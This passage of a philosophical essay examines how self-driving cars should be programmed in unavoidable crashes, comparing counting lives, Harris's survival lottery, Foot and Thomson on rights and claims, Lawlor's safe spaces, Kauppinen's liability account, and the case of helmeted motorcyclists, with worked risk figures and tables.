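Bracanović's own objection is that counting lives treats unequal people as equals. Passengers can work, read or sleep on the way and arrive sooner, while pedestrians benefit much less from self-driving cars, so it is unfair to give both groups the same share of the danger. This objection has some force when the choice is between a passenger and a pedestrian, but it doesn't help with a choice between seven pedestrians unless some of them benefit more from the cars than others.

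In practice, a mandatory rule might also put people off buying the cars. The study *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, based on surveys in Britain and Japan, found signs of this and suggests letting owners choose, at least at first. Bracanović supposes, for illustration, that there would be 100 road deaths a year with human drivers, 50 with self-driving cars and 25 if the cars also saved the larger group in every dilemma. If deaths fall in proportion to the number of people who switch, the mandate saves lives only if it deters fewer than a third of buyers. Someone choosing from behind Harsanyi's veil of ignorance to lower their own risk of death would have to take this into account, and might then reject the mandate.

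### The survival lottery

Hübner and White's main objection is that the reasoning would equally justify the scheme in Harris's *The Survival Lottery*, which almost everyone finds horrifying.

Harris imagines that surgeons have perfected organ transplants. Two patients, Y and Z, are dying because one needs a heart and the other needs lungs, and no spare organs are available. Y and Z point out that doctors could save them both by killing one healthy person. To keep doctors from picking victims off the street, the patients propose giving everyone a lottery number. Whenever a donor is needed, a computer draws the number of a suitable healthy person at random, and doctors kill that person to save two or more others. Fewer people would die early, so everyone's chance of reaching old age would rise.

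The same arithmetic applies to the survival lottery. If one healthy person's organs could save six patients, someone equally likely to be any of the seven would have a 6/7 risk of death without the lottery and a 1/7 risk with it. The lottery therefore reduces the risk more than the swerve does, which cuts it only to a third. Anyone who accepts the swerve because they are equally likely to be in any position seems to have at least as good a reason to accept the lottery.

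Harris takes the scheme seriously, and much of the paper consists of objections and the patients' answers to them. One objection is that people would live in terror of the draw. Harris replies that the chance of being chosen might be lower than the existing risk of dying on the roads, which frightens few people. Another suggestion is to take organs only from the dying, so that no third party is involved, but Y and Z complain that this treats the unlucky as a class whose lives matter less. They also deny that the healthy donor is more innocent than they are. Harris thinks the best hope of answering them may be an intuition that bringing about the donor's death differs morally from bringing about theirs.

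Hübner and White note that Gogoll and Müller treat it as an open question who counts among the people affected by a crash, and whether this includes pedestrians. Hübner and White reply that the contract argument gives no reason to exclude anybody, since a person is just as likely to be the bystander as to be anyone else.

### How a defender of counting could answer

One answer is to reject the lottery because it would fail by its own standard of saving lives. Singer (1977), in *Utility and the Survival Lottery*, sympathises with Harris about killing and letting die but thinks the scheme would probably lead to more deaths in the long run, because people who could count on a healthy stranger's organs would have less reason to look after their own health. Harris wanted to exclude patients who had brought their illness on themselves. Singer argues that nobody could identify these patients, since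 tobacco, alcohol, sugar, eggs, dangerous jobs and careless driving all contribute to disease, and so prudent people would be killed to save imprudent ones.

This lets a defender of counting reject the lottery without appealing to rights, but the argument also applies to cars. If groups of pedestrians knew that cars would swerve away from them, they would have a little less reason to look before stepping out, and people on the pavement would be at greater risk. Hevelke (2016), in *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme*, lists bad incentives among the main problems of programming cars to minimise injuries. The effect is probably much weaker than with organs, because running in front of a car remains dangerous and few people plan their crossings around a rare emergency manoeuvre.

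Singer also suggests making the lottery voluntary, so that only members run the risk or receive organs. This would answer the charge of unfairness. A voluntary scheme has no equivalent on the street, where a person can avoid being a possible target only by staying indoors.

A better answer is that the lottery, unlike the swerve, uses its victim to save the others. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, considers testing for this by asking whether the agent could still save the others if the one person had vanished beforehand. A surgeon who wants to cut up a healthy visitor for organs could not, because the surgeon needs the visitor's body. A self-driving car could still swerve onto the empty pavement. Thomson finds the test too simple, and thinks it permissible to turn the trolley even when the side track loops back towards the five and the one person's body is what stops the trolley.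 But some difference of this sort probably explains part of the horror at the lottery.

If so, a person can consistently reject the lottery and accept the swerve. But they can't derive the swerve from the seven equally likely positions alone, because someone who might be the donor or a patient has no selfish reason to care whether doctors use the victim or merely fail to avoid them. The person has to add a moral limit from outside the contract. Hübner and White's parallel therefore shows that the derivation fails, but not that its conclusion about cars is wrong. The parallel also makes it harder to dismiss the limit Hübner and White propose on the ground that self-interest doesn't support it.

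### Foot's rights

Hübner and White want crash software to give special protection to people who are not involved in an impending crash. They offer two reasons for this.

The first comes from Foot (1967), *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, which compares two medical cases. In one, doctors can either give their whole supply of a drug to one patient or save five others who need a fifth each. In the other, they could save several patients by killing one person for body parts. Most people would give the drug to the five but refuse to kill for the body parts, although the numbers may be the same. Foot again explains this by arguing that duties not to harm (negative duties) are stricter than duties to help (positive duties). In the drug case, the doctors are only choosing whom to aid, so they can save more people, whereas killing for body parts means injuring one person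 to aid others.

Each duty has a corresponding right. On this view, the bystander on the pavement has a negative right not to be injured by the car, while the six people in the road have only a positive right to be saved. The negative right takes precedence regardless of the numbers, so the car must stay in its lane.

Foot's trolley driver case suggests a reply. Since the driver will injure somebody either way, he faces only negative duties and should "do the least injury he can". The same reasoning applies to a car that must either brake and hit six people or swerve and hit one.

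Hübner and White answer this reply by saying that the programmer resembles Thomson's bystander at the switch more than the trolley driver, so that by not programming a swerve, the programmer only lets the six die. This is hard to accept, because the bystander has nothing to do with the trolley, whereas the company built the car, wrote all of its manoeuvres and sent it down the street. Thomson observes that a trolley driver who sits there still kills the five, because he is driving the trolley into them. A company whose car brakes into six people seems to be in much the same position. Besides, in 1985 Thomson thought that even the bystander may turn the trolley, so the comparison helps only those who side with Foot about that case, as Thomson later did.

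Another of Thomson's examples looks more promising for the bystander on the pavement, but it doesn't defeat Foot's reply. A tired surgeon has carelessly given five patients a chemical that ruined their organs. If they die, the surgeon will have killed them, yet the surgeon still may not cut up a healthy visitor to save them. Having endangered people therefore doesn't always permit killing someone else to reduce the number of one's victims. But the surgeon has already done what will kill the five, whereas for the car, as for the trolley driver, both possible collisions are still in the future.

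### Thomson's claims

The second basis avoids this problem. In a 1976 paper that Hübner and White retell, Thomson changes the trolley case. The five people on the main track are workmen who know the place is dangerous and are paid more for it. The person on the side track is picnicking there because the mayor invited them and promised that it was safe. The mayor is now at the switch. Thomson holds that the mayor must not turn the trolley, because the picnicker has a stronger claim against the mayor than the workmen do.

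Warnings, pay, promises, consent and carelessness can all affect the strength of a claim in this way. Hübner and White suggest that someone on a pavement or in a roadside café has a strong claim, because they may reasonably expect to be safe there, haven't chosen to mix with vehicles and don't share the benefits of self-driving cars. Foot's reply doesn't address this, since some people may have stronger claims than others even if a negative duty is owed to everyone.

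Claims can't easily justify a priority that ignores numbers, because six weaker claims might outweigh one stronger claim. Thomson's picnicker has priority over five workmen, but the workmen took extra pay for the danger and the picnicker has a personal promise from the mayor. A pedestrian on the pavement has no such promise from a carmaker, and the people who stepped into the road were not paid for the danger. The pedestrian's claim may also be weaker than it looks, since nearly everyone on a pavement has just crossed a road or is about to.

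### Where the two lines run

The two bases lead to the two definitions of an uninvolved person that gave different results for pedestrians crossing on green. Foot's definition protects anyone who would be unharmed if the car kept its course, and Thomson's protects anyone who may fairly expect to be safe where they are. The bystander on the pavement meets both definitions, so that case doesn't show how much they differ.

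| Person at risk | Foot's basis (negative rights) | Thomson's basis (stronger claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Customer in a roadside café, if the car swerves | uninvolved | uninvolved |
| Driver in the next lane, if the car swerves | uninvolved | involved |
| Pedestrian on a pavement towards which the car is already sliding | involved | uninvolved |
| Person who has run into the car's lane | involved | involved |

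A single emergency can fall under both of the middle two rows. Suppose a car is sliding on ice towards a pedestrian on the pavement, and it could steer back onto the road, where it would hit another car. Foot's basis protects the other driver, who would be unharmed if the sliding car did nothing, even if the pedestrian would probably die and the driver would get only a few bruises. Thomson's basis favours steering back, which is a much more plausible answer here.

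It is also easier to program than a rule based on "no action", because a map can show where the pavement is. "No action" has no clear meaning for a car whose software chooses a new path many times a second. On a bend, a car that stopped steering would leave the road, so its engineers would have to decide which path counts as doing nothing. They might choose staying in the current lane and braking fully, but this would already be a decision about whom to protect.

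Hübner and White deliberately don't choose between the definitions. They want to show that crash software needs a distinction of this kind, which German rules for automated driving also make, though worded differently. Engineers would have to choose, however, because the two definitions require opposite actions from the sliding car.

### Protect the uninvolved, then minimise

The proposal is a mixed rule. The car may not draw uninvolved people into a crash, even to reduce the number of deaths, but it minimises harm among the people already involved. This rule appears in the earlier tables as "spare the uninvolved, then count".

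Hübner and White claim several practical advantages for the mixed rule. A car that never enters certain areas is easier for other people to predict than one that recalculates everything, and its behaviour is easier to explain afterwards. A fixed limit also depends less on uncertain estimates, which seems right for a map-based limit but less so for one that depends on who entered the road voluntarily. They also expect the public to prefer the mixed rule. The surveys available to them found wide approval of cars that save the greater number, but they concede that these surveys didn't clearly separate involved from uninvolved people.

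They also appeal to self-interest. People may want the best average chance of survival, but they may also want to know that there are some places where no car will ever target them. The contract arithmetic leaves out this real benefit. But guaranteeing a safe pavement raises the average risk. Someone equally likely to be any of the seven accepts a risk of 0.171 instead of 0.057. With twelve people in the lane, someone equally likely to be any of the thirteen accepts about 0.185 instead of 0.031. The guarantee may be worth the added risk in the first case but not in the second, and a strict rule keeps it however large the added risk is.

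### Many small harms against one grave harm

Both injury minimisation and the second half of the mixed rule add up harms to different people, and some philosophers object to adding harms in this way. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen gives the example of a driver who must either risk permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or set off a rock slide that will wreck a thousand people's parked cars without hurting anyone. Kauppinen thinks the driver should set off the rock slide, although the driver should hit the cyclist if enough small losses could outweigh a large one.

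Kauppinen therefore proposes a principle called Minimize Relevant Harms. Under this principle, other things being equal, the car should minimise the sum of expected harms, leaving out any harm too slight to compete with the gravest one at stake. For example, car owners have a complaint if their cars are damaged, but it is too weak to count against an injury to a cyclist's arm.

A defender of injury minimisation can reply that the formula covers only injuries, which excludes parked cars, but many small injuries can still outweigh a much larger expected harm to one person. Suppose that braking hard would bruise fifty standing passengers on a self-driving bus, with a severity of 0.01 each, and braking gently would expose one pedestrian to an expected harm of 0.4. The bruises add up to 0.5, so under injury minimisation the bus should brake gently and endanger the pedestrian.

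The better reply is to accept the principle. Counting only serious and fatal injuries, as in the worked example of the six pedestrians, already does much of what Kauppinen asks. Under the principle, the car should still swerve in that example if other things are equal, because everybody there faces a substantial risk of the same kind of injury. Kauppinen agrees that a driver who must hit either one innocent person or three should steer towards the one. Other things may not be equal, for instance if the people in the road got there through their own recklessness.

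Accepting the principle brings a new difficulty, because Kauppinen states it only roughly and a programmer needs to know whether a small probability of a grave injury counts as a small harm. One manoeuvre might give each of a hundred people a 0.01 risk of death, while the alternative gives one person a 0.8 risk. If the car discards the hundred risks as too slight, it chooses a manoeuvre with one expected death over one with 0.8. It would be safer to judge relevance by the severity of the injury alone and use the probabilities only when adding up the harms, which would exclude bruises but keep small risks of death.

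### Equal chances

The philosopher John Taurek went much further in 1977 and denied that numbers matter even when everyone stands to lose the same. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, describes the central case, which is Foot's scarce drug again. David needs the whole supply, and five other people need a fifth each. Foot took it as obvious that the five should get it. Taurek would toss a coin to show equal respect for each person, giving all six a 50 percent chance. According to *A New Taurek Problem*, he would do so even with one person on one side and five hundred on the other. In his view, there is no standpoint from which the five deaths together are worse, because each of the five would lose only one life.

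If the car tossed a coin in the six-pedestrian case, everyone would have an equal chance of escaping it, but each of the six would face an injury risk of 0.1 and the bystander a risk of 0.2. To equalise the risks, the car would have to swerve one time in three, which would expose everyone to a risk of about 0.13. The total expected injury would be 0.8 with the coin, 0.93 with equal risks and 0.4 if the car always swerved.

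Neither lottery gives the bystander any priority, so someone who wants cars to keep off the pavement can't use Taurek's argument. It isn't clear that Taurek meant it for such cases. Thomson thinks Taurek might also recommend flipping a coin in the trolley case, but she notes that his paper is about whom to save, not whom one may harm.

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, examines one of Taurek's arguments. If a man could save either his own arm or a stranger's life, Taurek thinks he would be permitted to save his arm. Taurek adds that outsiders must have the same duty as this man, and concludes that they needn't save the life either. Parfit asks whether some difference between the man and the outsiders could block this step. One obvious difference is that the arm is his. People may be allowed to give their own bodies extra weight, but an empty car has no occupant to favour, so its programmers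 have no similar excuse for not comparing the losses.

Lawlor rejects the choice between counting people and giving them equal chances, and holds that numbers matter. One way to respect both would be a weighted lottery. For example, if the car swerved six times out of seven, the total expected injury would be about 0.51, and the bystander would keep some chance of escaping. Whether that chance is worth the extra injuries is debatable, and other road users would struggle to anticipate cars that behaved at random in emergencies.

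The defender's most direct reply is to return to the contract. Taurek himself made an exception for people who have agreed on a rule in advance. If islanders buy a boat together and agree that its captain should rescue the larger group in a disaster, the captain has a reason to do so, because the agreement gave every islander the best chance of rescue. Gogoll and Müller's mandatory setting would be an agreement of this kind, and it would treat people equally by giving each of them the same low risk before anyone knows who will be where. But the people on the pavement have not been asked to agree. The contract argument shows at most that agreeing would have been in their interest, and it may not show even that for someone who rarely steps into the road.

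## Careless pedestrians, careful motorcyclists and the fairness of the outcome

The contract argument treats the seven people in the six-pedestrian case as interchangeable, even though six of them stepped out in front of a car and the bystander stayed where cars don't go. If the car swerves, the bystander is harmed because of the other six people's mistake.

A similar complaint arises when a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. If the car is programmed to minimise injury, it hits the rider with the helmet, so that rider is hit because they took a precaution.

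People who find these outcomes unfair disagree about the remedy. Kauppinen thinks the harm should fall, where possible, on whoever is responsible for the emergency. Lawlor would protect certain places regardless of who is to blame.

### Six people run and one waits

Lawlor argues that a self-driving car should not swerve if this would put anyone else at risk, and thinks even people who would turn the trolley at the switch should agree. His main case, *Follow the Leader*, begins with seven adults waiting to cross a British road, where cars keep to the left. One sees a car coming, judges she has time, and runs. Five others run after her. The seventh thinks crossing is unsafe and stays on the pavement.

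The first runner is right. By the time the car arrives she is out of its lane, and nothing is coming the other way. The five who followed started later and ran more slowly, so they are still in its path. The car can't stop in time and has three options:

1. Brake in its lane and hit the five.
2. Swerve right, into the other lane, and hit the first runner.
3. Swerve left, onto the pavement, and hit the person who waited.

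Lawlor expects people to argue about the first two options but to find the third especially bad. The number of casualties can't explain this, because the second and third options each have one. He compares the case with *Three Way Switch*, in which a trolley is heading for five people and can be turned onto a side track to the right or the left, each with one person on it. Someone willing to turn the trolley has no obvious reason to avoid the left-hand track. Lawlor explains the difference simply by the fact that the person hit in the third option is on the pavement.

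This is also Lawlor's answer to Nyholm and Smids, who warned that trolley cases leave out much of what matters in traffic. He treats the cases as laboratory experiments, in which the philosopher changes one feature and asks what explains the change in people's judgements. On this view, his argument uses the differences between trolleys and cars, so they can't count against it.

Drivers often cross the middle of the road, for example to overtake or to get round a parked lorry. The norm against driving onto the pavement, especially at speed, is much stronger. Lawlor calls places with this kind of protection *safe spaces*, and also gives pedestrian crossings and traffic islands as examples. A car should stay out of these spaces even if it could save more people by entering one.

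Lawlor also counts the first runner as being in a safe space. He defines people as being in a safe space as long as they are not somewhere they shouldn't be, and she had reached a clear part of the road by judging the traffic correctly. If cars swerved to save the larger group, the five who ran after her would in effect get her killed. He therefore rejects both swerves, so the car brakes and hits the five.

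### Why Lawlor doesn't rely on blame

Blame could also explain *Follow the Leader*, since the five took a risk and the person on the pavement didn't. Lawlor accepts that this matters but doesn't want to base cars' crash programming on it.

In Lawlor's case *Freak Wind*, a gust blows two pedestrians into the road while a third manages to stay on the pavement. Oncoming traffic fills the other lane, so the car can either brake and hit the two or mount the pavement and hit the third. Nobody is to blame, yet Lawlor sees a strong presumption against driving onto the pavement. He also doubts that software could distinguish someone who stepped into the road from someone pushed by the wind or a psychopath.

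The judgement seems less firm here than in *Follow the Leader*. If some people are more willing to swerve when the pair in the road are blameless, then blame was probably part of why swerving looked so bad before.

In *Pillion Passenger*, a car and a cyclist in the lane beside it are approaching a junction at 30 mph on a green light. A motorcyclist carrying a passenger jumps the red light and cuts across them. The car will hit the motorcycle if it brakes and the cyclist if it swerves left. The motorcyclist is at fault, but the passenger isn't, so Lawlor thinks asking who put themselves in danger won't settle the case.

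He asks instead who was responsible for preventing each harm. The motorcyclist was responsible for keeping the passenger safe, and the car is responsible for not endangering the cyclist. The same reasoning allows the car to brake hard with another vehicle behind it, because the driver behind is responsible for leaving enough space.

*Pillion Passenger* is weaker evidence against using blame than Lawlor suggests. Each side has one blameless person, and one side also has a culpable rider, so a car programmed to prioritise blameless people would have no reason to swerve either. A harder test would involve a driver who jumps the light with three children in the back. A car programmed to prioritise blameless people would have a reason to hit the cyclist, while Lawlor's car would still brake.

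Lawlor's definition still involves some judgement of conduct. The first runner and the five who follow her are all in the road, and she is protected because she timed her run well. The software could avoid this judgement by protecting everyone outside the car's lane, however they got there. It would then follow the lane rule, with an exception for swerves that endanger nobody.

### How much risk the constraint allows

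Safe spaces limit what a car may do, but the car doesn't have to make them as safe as possible. Lawlor gives the example of a self-driving car that detects another car veering towards two pedestrians on the pavement. The self-driving car could save them by driving into the other car's path, at some risk to its own passenger. Lawlor thinks it shouldn't, because the inside of a car is also a safe space.

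The limit itself is very strict. In a case that Lawlor adapts from Nyholm and Smids, a truck appears in front of a car with five passengers. If the car stays on course, it has a 90 percent chance of a collision, in which each passenger would have a 40 percent chance of dying. If it swerves, it has a 10 percent chance of hitting a pedestrian on the pavement, who would then have a 10 percent chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is

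*Staying on course: 5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 1.8*

*Swerving: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01*

Lawlor thinks the car should stay on course. He would allow a swerve only if the risk to the pedestrian were negligible. He considers a 1 percent chance of death far too high, though he doesn't say what risk would count as negligible.

To support this, Lawlor changes Thomson's case of the surgeon. In his version, the surgeon can save five patients by performing a procedure on a healthy visitor that has only a 1 percent chance of killing him. It would still be wrong to do this without the visitor's consent, so Lawlor concludes that a small risk doesn't remove the moral constraint.

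This comparison is not very convincing, because the surgeon, unlike the car, would be using one person to save the others. It is also hard to argue that people would accept Lawlor's rule for their own protection. A person who was equally likely to be any of the six would face a 30 percent risk of death if the car stayed on course and a 0.17 percent risk if it swerved. The rule would make them safer only if they had at least a 97 percent chance of being the pedestrian. *Follow the Leader* gives a good reason to protect the pavement, but not one strong enough to justify such a large difference in risk.

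### Three students and a man on the footpath

Kauppinen's argument centres on responsibility. In the case *Reckless*, Tom, Dick and Harry are racing each other home from a party. They jump over a wall and land in front of Ricky's truck. Ricky can't stop in time and can avoid them only by steering onto the footpath, where Sven is walking back to work after lunch.

Kauppinen holds that steering towards Sven would be wrong. Nobody would have had to bear any risk if the students had looked where they were going, and it is unfair to make someone who had no part in their fun bear the harm it leads to. Their recklessness makes the students liable to harm, so hitting them wouldn't violate their rights.

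The idea comes from the ethics of self-defence. If three robbers are about to kill a woman for her wallet and she can survive only by killing all three, most people think she may do so. The robbers have lost their right not to be killed in this way. Kauppinen notes one difference: the robbers threaten their victim, whereas the students threaten nobody and only create a situation in which somebody must be at risk. The account therefore needs its own conditions. People are responsible for such a situation, and so liable, if

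- they were in a position to know that their action carried a real risk of creating it,
- they could have done something else without unreasonable cost, and
- they acted voluntarily.

The students meet all of these conditions. If they had been running from a terrorist attack, they would fail the second. In Lawlor's case, the wind blows two people into the road, so they fail the third.

Kauppinen tests the first condition with *Lost Runners*. Three men running the Stockholm marathon follow misleading signs onto a road that is open to traffic. They have every reason to believe it is closed, so they pay little attention and end up in front of a car. The driver can avoid them only by steering towards Ned, who is walking back to work. The runners caused the emergency just as the students did, but they couldn't have known the road was open, so they keep their rights. With four equally innocent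 people at risk, Kauppinen thinks the driver should steer towards Ned.

The two cases differ only in what the people in the road could have known. Injury minimisation and Lawlor's rule each treat them alike. Kauppinen's account distinguishes the cases, which counts in its favour because many people would feel differently about the students and the runners.

### Why liability is different from desert

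Kauppinen treats the three students who run across the road as liable to harm, not as deserving to die. People deserve harm when they have done something that makes suffering a fitting response. Liability matters only when someone has to be harmed and there is a choice about who. If Ricky's truck could stop in time, the students' recklessness would be no reason to hit them.

Kauppinen takes the clearest illustration from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. A driver keeps a car in good order and always drives carefully, but a freak event sends it out of control towards a pedestrian. Although the driver has done nothing blameworthy, McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill the driver in self-defence if there is no other way to survive, because the driver chose an activity known to endanger others. Kauppinen doubts that such a careful driver is liable to be killed, but agrees that being blameless doesn't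 rule out liability.

Liability also comes in degrees. The careful driver is only slightly liable, so the pedestrian should accept some of the harm if it can be shared. Suppose the pedestrian could survive by deflecting the car into a tree, but the driver would lose a leg and the pedestrian would lose a finger. Kauppinen thinks the pedestrian should do this rather than kill the driver.

One objection is that Sven also took a risk, because cars sometimes leave the road. Kauppinen replies that nothing is completely free of risk and distinguishes two kinds of bad luck. The students lost a gamble they had chosen to take, whereas Sven was doing something that nobody would reasonably consider a gamble. The boundary between the two kinds isn't sharp, but these cases are clearly on opposite sides of it.

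The resulting rule is a presumption that anyone who can choose where harm falls should direct it away from people who aren't liable and towards people who are, ideally in proportion to their liability. This takes priority over minimising harm, though special obligations or the need to avert a catastrophe could override it. Kauppinen doesn't say how many reckless people would have to be harmed for the outcome to count as a catastrophe.

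### Risk to the person in the car

Another of Kauppinen's cases involves a careful owner of a self-driving car rather than a careful driver. Jerry's car is well maintained but goes out of control through no fault of his and heads for Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can avoid her only by crashing into a ravine with Jerry inside.

Kauppinen argues that the car should normally put the greater share of the risk on Jerry, because he chose to travel in a heavy machine that could foreseeably endanger others, while Janey only lay down in a park. The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin object that somebody like Jerry did the same as other users and was merely unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck may clear Jerry of blame but doesn't make it fair for Janey to bear the result of his choice.

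A human driver in this position might be permitted to save their own life, because morality rarely demands that people sacrifice themselves. That reason doesn't apply to a programmer, who is a third party to both Jerry and Janey. Since Jerry's liability is low, Kauppinen suggests that the car could divide the risk between them by choosing at random, perhaps with a 4/5 chance of endangering Jerry and a 1/5 chance of endangering Janey. This doesn't raise the expected number of deaths, because either choice puts one life at about the same risk.

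Lawlor takes a very different view of passengers. In his case *Mountain Side*, five pedestrians run out in front of a car on a cliff road, and the car could avoid them by driving over the edge with its one passenger. Lawlor says it shouldn't, because the passenger is in a car that is driving legally and is where they are allowed to be.

Kauppinen's principles probably support braking here too, since five reckless adults would be more liable than the passenger. Kauppinen and Lawlor disagree when the people outside the car are blameless. If the five were lost marathon runners, only the passenger would have any liability, so Kauppinen's principles would require the car to leave the road, while Lawlor would still protect the passenger.

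Kauppinen has the better argument about an adult who chooses to drive out for lunch. That argument doesn't apply to a child in the back seat, who didn't choose the trip, or to a patient on the way to hospital, who had no reasonable alternative. A car that followed the principle would need to know who was on board and why they were travelling.

### What the car would have to know

Kauppinen saw this need for knowledge as the main obstacle. A car that minimises expected harm can work from speeds, distances and injury statistics, but one that shifts risk towards liable people must also work out what each person knew and whether they had a choice. People make such judgements every day, for example when they resent a passenger who pushes them carelessly but not one who loses their balance. Kauppinen doubted that present or near-future cars could pick up such cues in time.

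Kauppinen concludes that self-driving cars might save lives overall but "not necessarily save the right lives", and doesn't want to ban them for this. One compromise is to accept some injustice in rare cases in exchange for fewer crashes. Another is to have humans take over the driving wherever collisions with pedestrians are likely, which would probably cause more accidents in total.

The second compromise is hard for human drivers to follow, because a person with half a second to react will seldom weigh anybody's responsibility. *Reckless* makes such judgements look easier than they are. Ricky understands the situation from the men's appearance and the time of year. Software that learned to do the same would guess who is reckless from age, sex and clothing, and would sometimes get people killed because of a stereotype.

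Better software would read gestures and faces more accurately, but it could not recover facts its sensors never recorded. A student who jumps over a wall for fun and one who jumps over it to escape an attacker may look the same from the road.

The car would therefore have to act on probabilities, and Kauppinen doesn't explain how. One method is to give harm less weight when the person is probably liable, much as some planners include responsibility as a term in their cost function. Take the earlier figures for the six-pedestrian case, an expected harm of 1.2 for braking and 0.4 for swerving. Suppose that harm to the six counts fully if they are blameless and not at all if they were reckless, and that *c* is the probability that they are blameless. Swerving then has the lower score if

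*1.2 × c > 0.4*

which is true when *c* is above one third. The car would drive into the bystander even if it thought the six had probably been reckless. Giving no weight at all to reckless people is harsher than anything Kauppinen proposes, and a milder discount would make the car swerve at still lower values of *c*. If the objection to swerving is that it violates the bystander's rights, a discount on the other side of the scale doesn't capture it.

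### Children, people crossing lawfully and jaywalkers

In each row of the next table, the car can avoid the people in the road only by hitting one person on the pavement, and swerving causes less expected harm.

| People in the road | Injury minimisation | Lawlor's safe spaces | Kauppinen's liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing students | swerve | brake | brake |
| Three lost marathon runners | swerve | brake | swerve |
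| Six young children | swerve | brake | swerve |
| Six adults crossing on green | swerve | no clear answer | swerve |
| Six adults jaywalking | swerve | brake | probably brake |

Six young children who run into the road can't understand the risk, so they aren't liable, and on Kauppinen's view the car should swerve. Lawlor raises the example of children as a reason not to rely on responsibility. He doubts that software can judge ages accurately, which a rule about places doesn't require. Under that rule, though, the car hits six children to protect one adult. Many people who would let the car hit the three students will find this much harder to accept, which suggests that their view of the students did rest on blame.

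Six adults crossing on a green signal have done nothing wrong and bear no liability, so Kauppinen's car minimises harm by hitting the bystander instead. If the car had an adult user on board and could crash into a wall, it should normally do that, because only the user would be liable.

This case is harder for Lawlor. He counts a pedestrian crossing as a safe space, so the car enters a safe space whatever it does. His general conclusion against swerving still implies that the car should brake, but the idea of safe spaces no longer explains why. He would need a separate reason for protecting the bystander rather than the six, such as the value of predictable cars.

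The usual objection in the case of jaywalkers is that nobody should die for crossing in the wrong place. This would defeat a view based on what people deserve, but Kauppinen can answer that the car isn't punishing anyone and that somebody will be hit whatever it does. That answer is fair if the bystander would otherwise suffer the same kind of injury.

It fails if the harms are very unequal. Suppose that braking would probably kill a jaywalker and swerving would probably break a bystander's wrist. A jaywalker is only slightly liable, and an innocent person should accept a small harm to spare someone like this a much greater one. Kauppinen's account can therefore let the car swerve, but Lawlor's can't, because a likely broken wrist is far from a negligible risk. The complaint about jaywalkers is strongest against fixed limits like Lawlor's, even though they involve no judgement about what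 anybody deserves.

Great Britain has no general offence of jaywalking, while other countries fine people for it. Lawlor accepts that his rule may give different answers in different countries, because people's safety depends on where the law allows them to be. That may be a reasonable way to decide where pedestrians can expect protection, but it is an odder reason for the same step off the kerb to be fatal in one country and not in another.

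### The motorcyclist with the helmet

The two motorcyclists pose a different problem, because neither of them caused the emergency. Goodall (2014) uses the case in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* to show what goes wrong when a car simply minimises harm. Such a car would hit the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. Goodall expects many people to find this unfair because "those who paid for safety are targeted" while those who didn't are spared.

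Gurney (2016), in *Crashing into the Unknown*, adds figures from American road-safety agencies. Wearing a helmet reduces a motorcyclist's risk of death by at least 22 percent and of brain injury by at least 41 percent. At the time, 19 states and the District of Columbia required all motorcyclists to wear helmets, and about 86 percent of riders there did, compared with 55 percent in states without such a requirement. Where helmets are required, a car that hit the helmeted rider instead of the unhelmeted one would be sparing the rider who was breaking the law.

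Goodall points out that, by the same logic, a self-driving car minimising injuries would aim for the car with the better safety rating. Goodall also cites an analysis of fatal American crashes which found that, in the same collision, a woman was 28 percent more likely to die than a man of similar age, a 70-year-old driver three times as likely as a 20-year-old, and a drunk driver twice as likely as a sober one. A car that could recognise these differences among occupants would steer towards men, the young and the sober.

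Gurney shows that even comparing vehicles can be difficult. He compares a 2015 Mercedes saloon, which had the IIHS's highest safety award, with a heavier 2011 Jeep, which had no award and did poorly in side impacts. The IIHS warns that a larger vehicle without an award may protect people better than a smaller one with it. A self-driving car might therefore penalise someone for buying a safe vehicle without reducing anyone's injuries.

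### Does the rule discourage helmets?

Gurney and the philosopher Patrick Lin both worry that riders would stop wearing helmets to avoid becoming the preferred target. Lin also suggests that car makers known for safety could lose customers. *Algorithmic decision-making in AVs* (2019) uses the term "false incentives" for this effect.

For a rider who weighs the risks, the effect should be tiny. Suppose that a helmet cuts the risk of death in any crash by 22 percent. Let *N* be the number of crashes that a rider without a helmet can expect, and let *T* be the extra crashes that a helmet brings because self-driving cars choose its wearer. Wearing the helmet is more dangerous only if

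*0.78 × (N + T) > N*

which requires *T* to be more than 28 percent of *N*. Cars would have to face this exact dilemma so often that it added more than a quarter to a rider's crashes. Nobody expects anything close to that, and a more effective helmet would raise the threshold further.

Riders may not do this calculation, but news that cars steer towards riders with helmets could put some of them off wearing one. The objection about incentives is still much weaker than the one about fairness, because the rider with the helmet has a complaint even if nobody changes their behaviour.

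Riding without a helmet makes an injury worse but doesn't help create the emergency, so it doesn't make a rider liable as Kauppinen defines liability. The definition therefore doesn't support the view, held by some people, that the car should hit the rider without a helmet for being reckless. Taken literally, neither rider is liable under this definition, so the car would minimise harm by hitting the rider with the helmet.

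The reasoning behind the account supports a different answer, because if it is unfair to shift the harm from one person's risky choice onto somebody else, the rider who chose to go without a helmet should bear the extra danger. The car could achieve this by estimating both riders' injuries as if both wore helmets. The estimates would then be equal, and some other difference, or chance, would decide which rider the car hits.

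Other differences, such as impact speed, would often matter more than the helmet. On Monfort and Mueller's curve for pedestrians, an impact only about 4 km/h slower carries a 22 percent lower risk. If the relation is roughly similar for motorcyclists, the helmet would determine the choice only when the two impact speeds were almost equal.

### The same choice in every car

A human driver in this dilemma might hit either rider, depending on reflexes and luck. Liu (2018), in *Three Types of Structural Discrimination Introduced by Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that cars running the same code will all make the same choice, which consistently shifts risk from one group to another. Having rival manufacturers may not prevent this, since learning systems with similar goals and constraints could arrive at similar behaviour.

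If a collision kills a rider without a helmet half of the time, and a helmet reduces the risk of death by 22 percent, then a rider with a helmet has a 39 percent risk of dying.

| Whom the cars hit | Deaths with a helmet | Deaths without a helmet | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either rider, equally often | 195 | 250 | 445 |
| Always the rider with the helmet | 390 | 0 | 390 |
| Always the rider without one | 0 | 500 | 500 |

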